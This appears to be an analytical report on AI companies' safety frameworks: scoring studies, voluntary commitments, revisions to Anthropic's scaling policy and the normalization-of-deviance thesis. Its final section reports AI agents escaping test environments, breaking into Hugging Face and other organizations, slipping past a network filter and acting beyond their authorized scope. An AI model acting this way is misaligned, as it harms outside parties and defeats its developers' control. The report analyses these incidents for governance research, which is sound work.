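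Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. No company reached 50 percent in any of the four areas.

These scores look terrible partly because the criteria describe what a reactor operator might have after decades of practice. It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI developers have already promised. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any of the twelve companies had earned on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54 percent. The typical company could triple its score by copying promises that its competitors had already published.

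The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary framework combining the best promises scored 75 percent and the median company 20 percent. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so a developer without them has probably chosen not to have them. In risk analysis, even the combined framework scored only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do some of what the criteria require. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

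Some of the best promises came from companies that don't build the most capable models. NVIDIA's framework includes regular safety drills, and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, has a formal risk committee. The leading developers could learn from these, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that an ambitious promise is easier to publish when a company faces less pressure to carry it out. (They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.)

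The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, so a badly designed process can get full marks. For example, a company that set a capability threshold absurdly high would still get credit for having one. Rankings also depend on what the assessors count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers conduct outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

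### Whether companies do what they say

The fullest study of AI developers' conduct covers the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House starting in 2023. Most companies made them before they had a safety framework. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 signers, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

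OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 questions, and Apple satisfied four. The average score was about 53 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later.

The companies did best, at 92 percent, on helping people recognize sound and images made by AI. But many earned these points because they made no such models and so had nothing to label. The companies did worst on guarding their models' weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and eleven scores of zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7 percent.) Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

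A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail. The researchers were also lenient in places. They credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also could not tell whether a company had changed anything because of its promise. To make this easier to judge, Wang and colleagues suggest that signers publish a report six months later on what they have done.

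Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google (DeepMind for the framework) | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The companies rank in a similar order in both columns, which might mean that those with better frameworks also keep more of their promises. But both studies give higher scores to companies that publish a lot, so a company could do well in both by publishing more, without being more careful.

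The evidence on the frameworks themselves consists mostly of individual cases. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI published the final version the following month without any such thresholds.

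Anthropic has both kept to its framework and fallen short of it. In May 2025 it applied its stronger safeguards to a new model without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold. But its biological weapons classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months. The public learned of this only because Anthropic disclosed it. Neither scoring study could have found that failure, because the documents described the safeguard correctly.

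### Whether following a framework lowers risk

Anthropic says its policy led it to build more accurate classifiers, because it could not release certain models without them, and that some other companies have since built similar ones. This is a company's account of its own success, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a framework can change what engineers work on. It doesn't show that fewer people have tried to make a weapon or that fewer would succeed.

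Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial to learn more about the biological risk. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. Newer models undermine reassuring results more than alarming ones. If an old model helped beginners grow a virus, a newer one very probably would too, but a finding that the old model was useless to them is weak evidence that its successor would be.

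Researchers seldom have others check whether safeguards work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack testing of its main claim. The sample is small, and one person did all the coding. Even so, Navaie calculates that the true share of papers with such a check is unlikely to be above 28 percent. Nine of the ten papers did acknowledge their own limitations.

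A real test of whether frameworks improve safety would need counts of incidents and near misses, reported on the same terms by developers with and without frameworks. The new state and European reporting rules could eventually supply some of these counts. But almost every leading American developer has a framework, and the Chinese companies without one, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, differ from the American developers in many other ways. It may be more practical to study one safeguard at a time, for example by comparing incidents before and after a company introduces it.

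OpenAI's framework had the second-highest score, but the company's agents still broke into another company's systems in July 2026. So a relatively good framework is not enough to prevent a serious incident. Nobody can tell from one incident whether OpenAI would have had more without the framework.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to hold back any model whose risk it could not keep acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now publishes the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do, along with a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following alone.

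Some promises to delay remain, and they depend on competitors. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force since July, they cover only "highly capable" models. Such a model could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or would show that automated research was dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay one in two situations:

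- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

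Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or secretive. This policy depends heavily on what companies can prove to one another. If three developers adopted it and none published enough for the others to judge its safety, all three could go ahead with a dangerous model without breaking their word. If they all published convincing evidence of safety, the policy would hold each of them to the standard of the others.

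Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. One company alone might also be unable to implement the safeguards for later levels, since RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible." Anthropic could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

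Anthropic mainly argues that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen," and it withdrew its promise to pause before anyone had tested it.

In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals, which it says are not firm commitments, and grades its own progress towards them. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to meet it. In its new Risk Reports, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it.

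Critics disagreed about whether this was a fair exchange. The blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and said the change raised the question of whether anyone could trust its promises. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, so it could change the text without breaking it. But a promise gives little protection when people most need it if the company can withdraw it once it becomes too hard to keep.

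GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. GovAI valued the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

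GovAI's argument is strong if Anthropic would certainly have broken the old promise, but nobody knows whether it would have. By Anthropic's account, the promise was also useful before anyone tested it, because it led to better classifiers. A team that misses a goal in the roadmap will have to admit it publicly, but missing it doesn't automatically delay a release.

xAI loosened its framework in 2025. In the February draft it committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers certain documents. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes and contrasted them with Anthropic's long public explanation of its own. This suggests that the norm against weakening a framework affected Anthropic more than xAI.

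### Drift or learning

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are structurally inclined to drift towards disaster, even if everyone involved means well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalized deviance when she studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, people who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe, and managers overruled engineers who argued that the cold might make the seals fail.

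A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Before the Challenger disaster, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been about a 38 percent chance of 24 successes in a row.

Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind this kind of drift. Competition makes safety work look like delay, earlier successes give false assurance, the division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, and outside oversight slowly loses its independence. Their example of lost independence is Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification that the federal regulator nominally oversaw. AI developers likewise define their own thresholds, test their own models and decide whether they have passed.

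On this view, a framework offers less protection than it seems to, because its standards can slip even when people complete every step honestly. For example, a safety team might write a report on every model but accept a slightly worse result each time because the previous model caused no trouble.

Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. A review they cite found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, including rail and healthcare. This makes the thesis more plausible for AI companies, but it also suggests that many organizations drift without a catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues also concede that the people building AI are much more aware of its dangers than NASA or Boeing were of the dangers in their own work at a comparable stage, but doubt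 that this awareness is enough.

They also concede that revisions to safety policies fit a more favorable explanation, that companies are learning. Anthropic has long described its policy as a living document and wants risk governance in this field to be "iterative." A company that never revised a policy written in 2023 would now be applying rules designed for chatbots to systems that write and run code on their own.

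Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or deviance is becoming normal. Researchers would collect every version of the frameworks, code the direction of each change, and compare the dates of the changes with those of competitive events and new safety findings. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and provisions about competitors should become entrenched.

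They have not carried out this test. Anthropic's change log allows a rough first attempt with some of its revisions:

| Date | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allows six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three | Looser | Frequent testing left less time for better testing |
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for models that speed up AI research | Stricter | Rapid progress could outpace evaluation |
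| May 2025 | Stops requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at the third safety level | Looser | Theft by insiders adds little to the threats this level addresses |
| February 2026 | Drops the promise to hold models back whatever competitors do | Looser | A pause by one company could leave the pace to the least careful |
| April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter | None in the log |
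| July 2026 | Shares fully unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows |

The changes go in both directions, and only the February revision gives competition as a reason. That revision closely matches the drift prediction, since it made the language more permissive and added an appendix about competitors. But Anthropic also made it partly because it had learned that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. A researcher would have trouble coding the revision as purely drift or purely learning.

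A developer's stated reasons can't establish why it revised its framework. The managers who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed it was safe and could have given technical reasons for each step. The timing of a revision is harder to rationalize. The May 2025 change, for instance, came in the same month that Anthropic first put its third-level safeguards into use. Anthropic may have examined the threat more carefully because it was about to apply the standard, or it may have relaxed the standard to meet it.

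The timing of a revision is weak evidence that competition prompted it, because competitive events are so common in this industry. Suppose competitors release important models at random, on average once every three weeks. There is then about a 49 percent chance that any given revision comes within two weeks after a release. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between the policy's publication and July 2026, so about four of those revisions would fall in that window by coincidence. To find a pattern that chance couldn't explain, researchers would need to study many companies' revisions and list the competitive events before looking at the revision dates.

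### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. Both companies then paused some of their work. If their written frameworks required the pauses, then the frameworks affected what the companies did, but if executives made the decision at the time, the pauses are better evidence of those executives' judgment and the pressure on them.

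OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra looks most like a developer treating its framework as a binding rule. On August 7, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework, and had paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. The 2025 version of the framework called for safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It classified Astra as Critical on September 1 and began a limited release two days later.

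Under an if-then commitment, a developer promises a delay and stronger safeguards if a model has a dangerous ability. However, Stelling and colleagues had found that OpenAI's framework described security measures in detail for the level below Critical but not for Critical. The company therefore had to settle part of the rule while applying it. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

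OpenAI's other decisions are harder to trace to a threshold. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack. In September an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, and the company announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed government websites. Later that month, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

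Thresholds measure ability, but these decisions were based on what the models had done and how poorly OpenAI had contained them. Although general clauses on security might cover such cases, an outsider who had read the thresholds could hardly have predicted the pauses.

In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its written policy permitted this pause but did not require it. Anthropic promises to delay only highly capable models, and there is no sign that it had declared any model to be one. Since April, the policy has also explicitly allowed the company to pause in other circumstances.

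If a company pauses because a written rule requires it, outsiders know what should happen the next time a model reaches the same level. If the company went ahead that time, it would have to explain why, and in California it might have to answer to the attorney general. A one-off decision to pause creates a much weaker expectation, or none, because executives can later say truthfully that circumstances have changed.

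Voluntary pauses could also mean that the norm now extends beyond the written frameworks. People often follow unwritten norms, and both companies stopped work in situations their thresholds did not clearly cover and explained themselves publicly. Neither company treated its agents' escapes as routine, which counts against the strongest version of the drift thesis.

But in most of these cases the pause followed an incident that had embarrassed the company or harmed someone else, and both developers were already under federal investigation. Almost any company might stop under those conditions. The shelved release is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned product after its own tests, though this too happened during a crisis. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but the company itself decides when it is confident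 enough. It would be much better evidence of a norm if a developer stopped outside a crisis because a private test crossed a published threshold, even though a competitor was about to release a stronger model.
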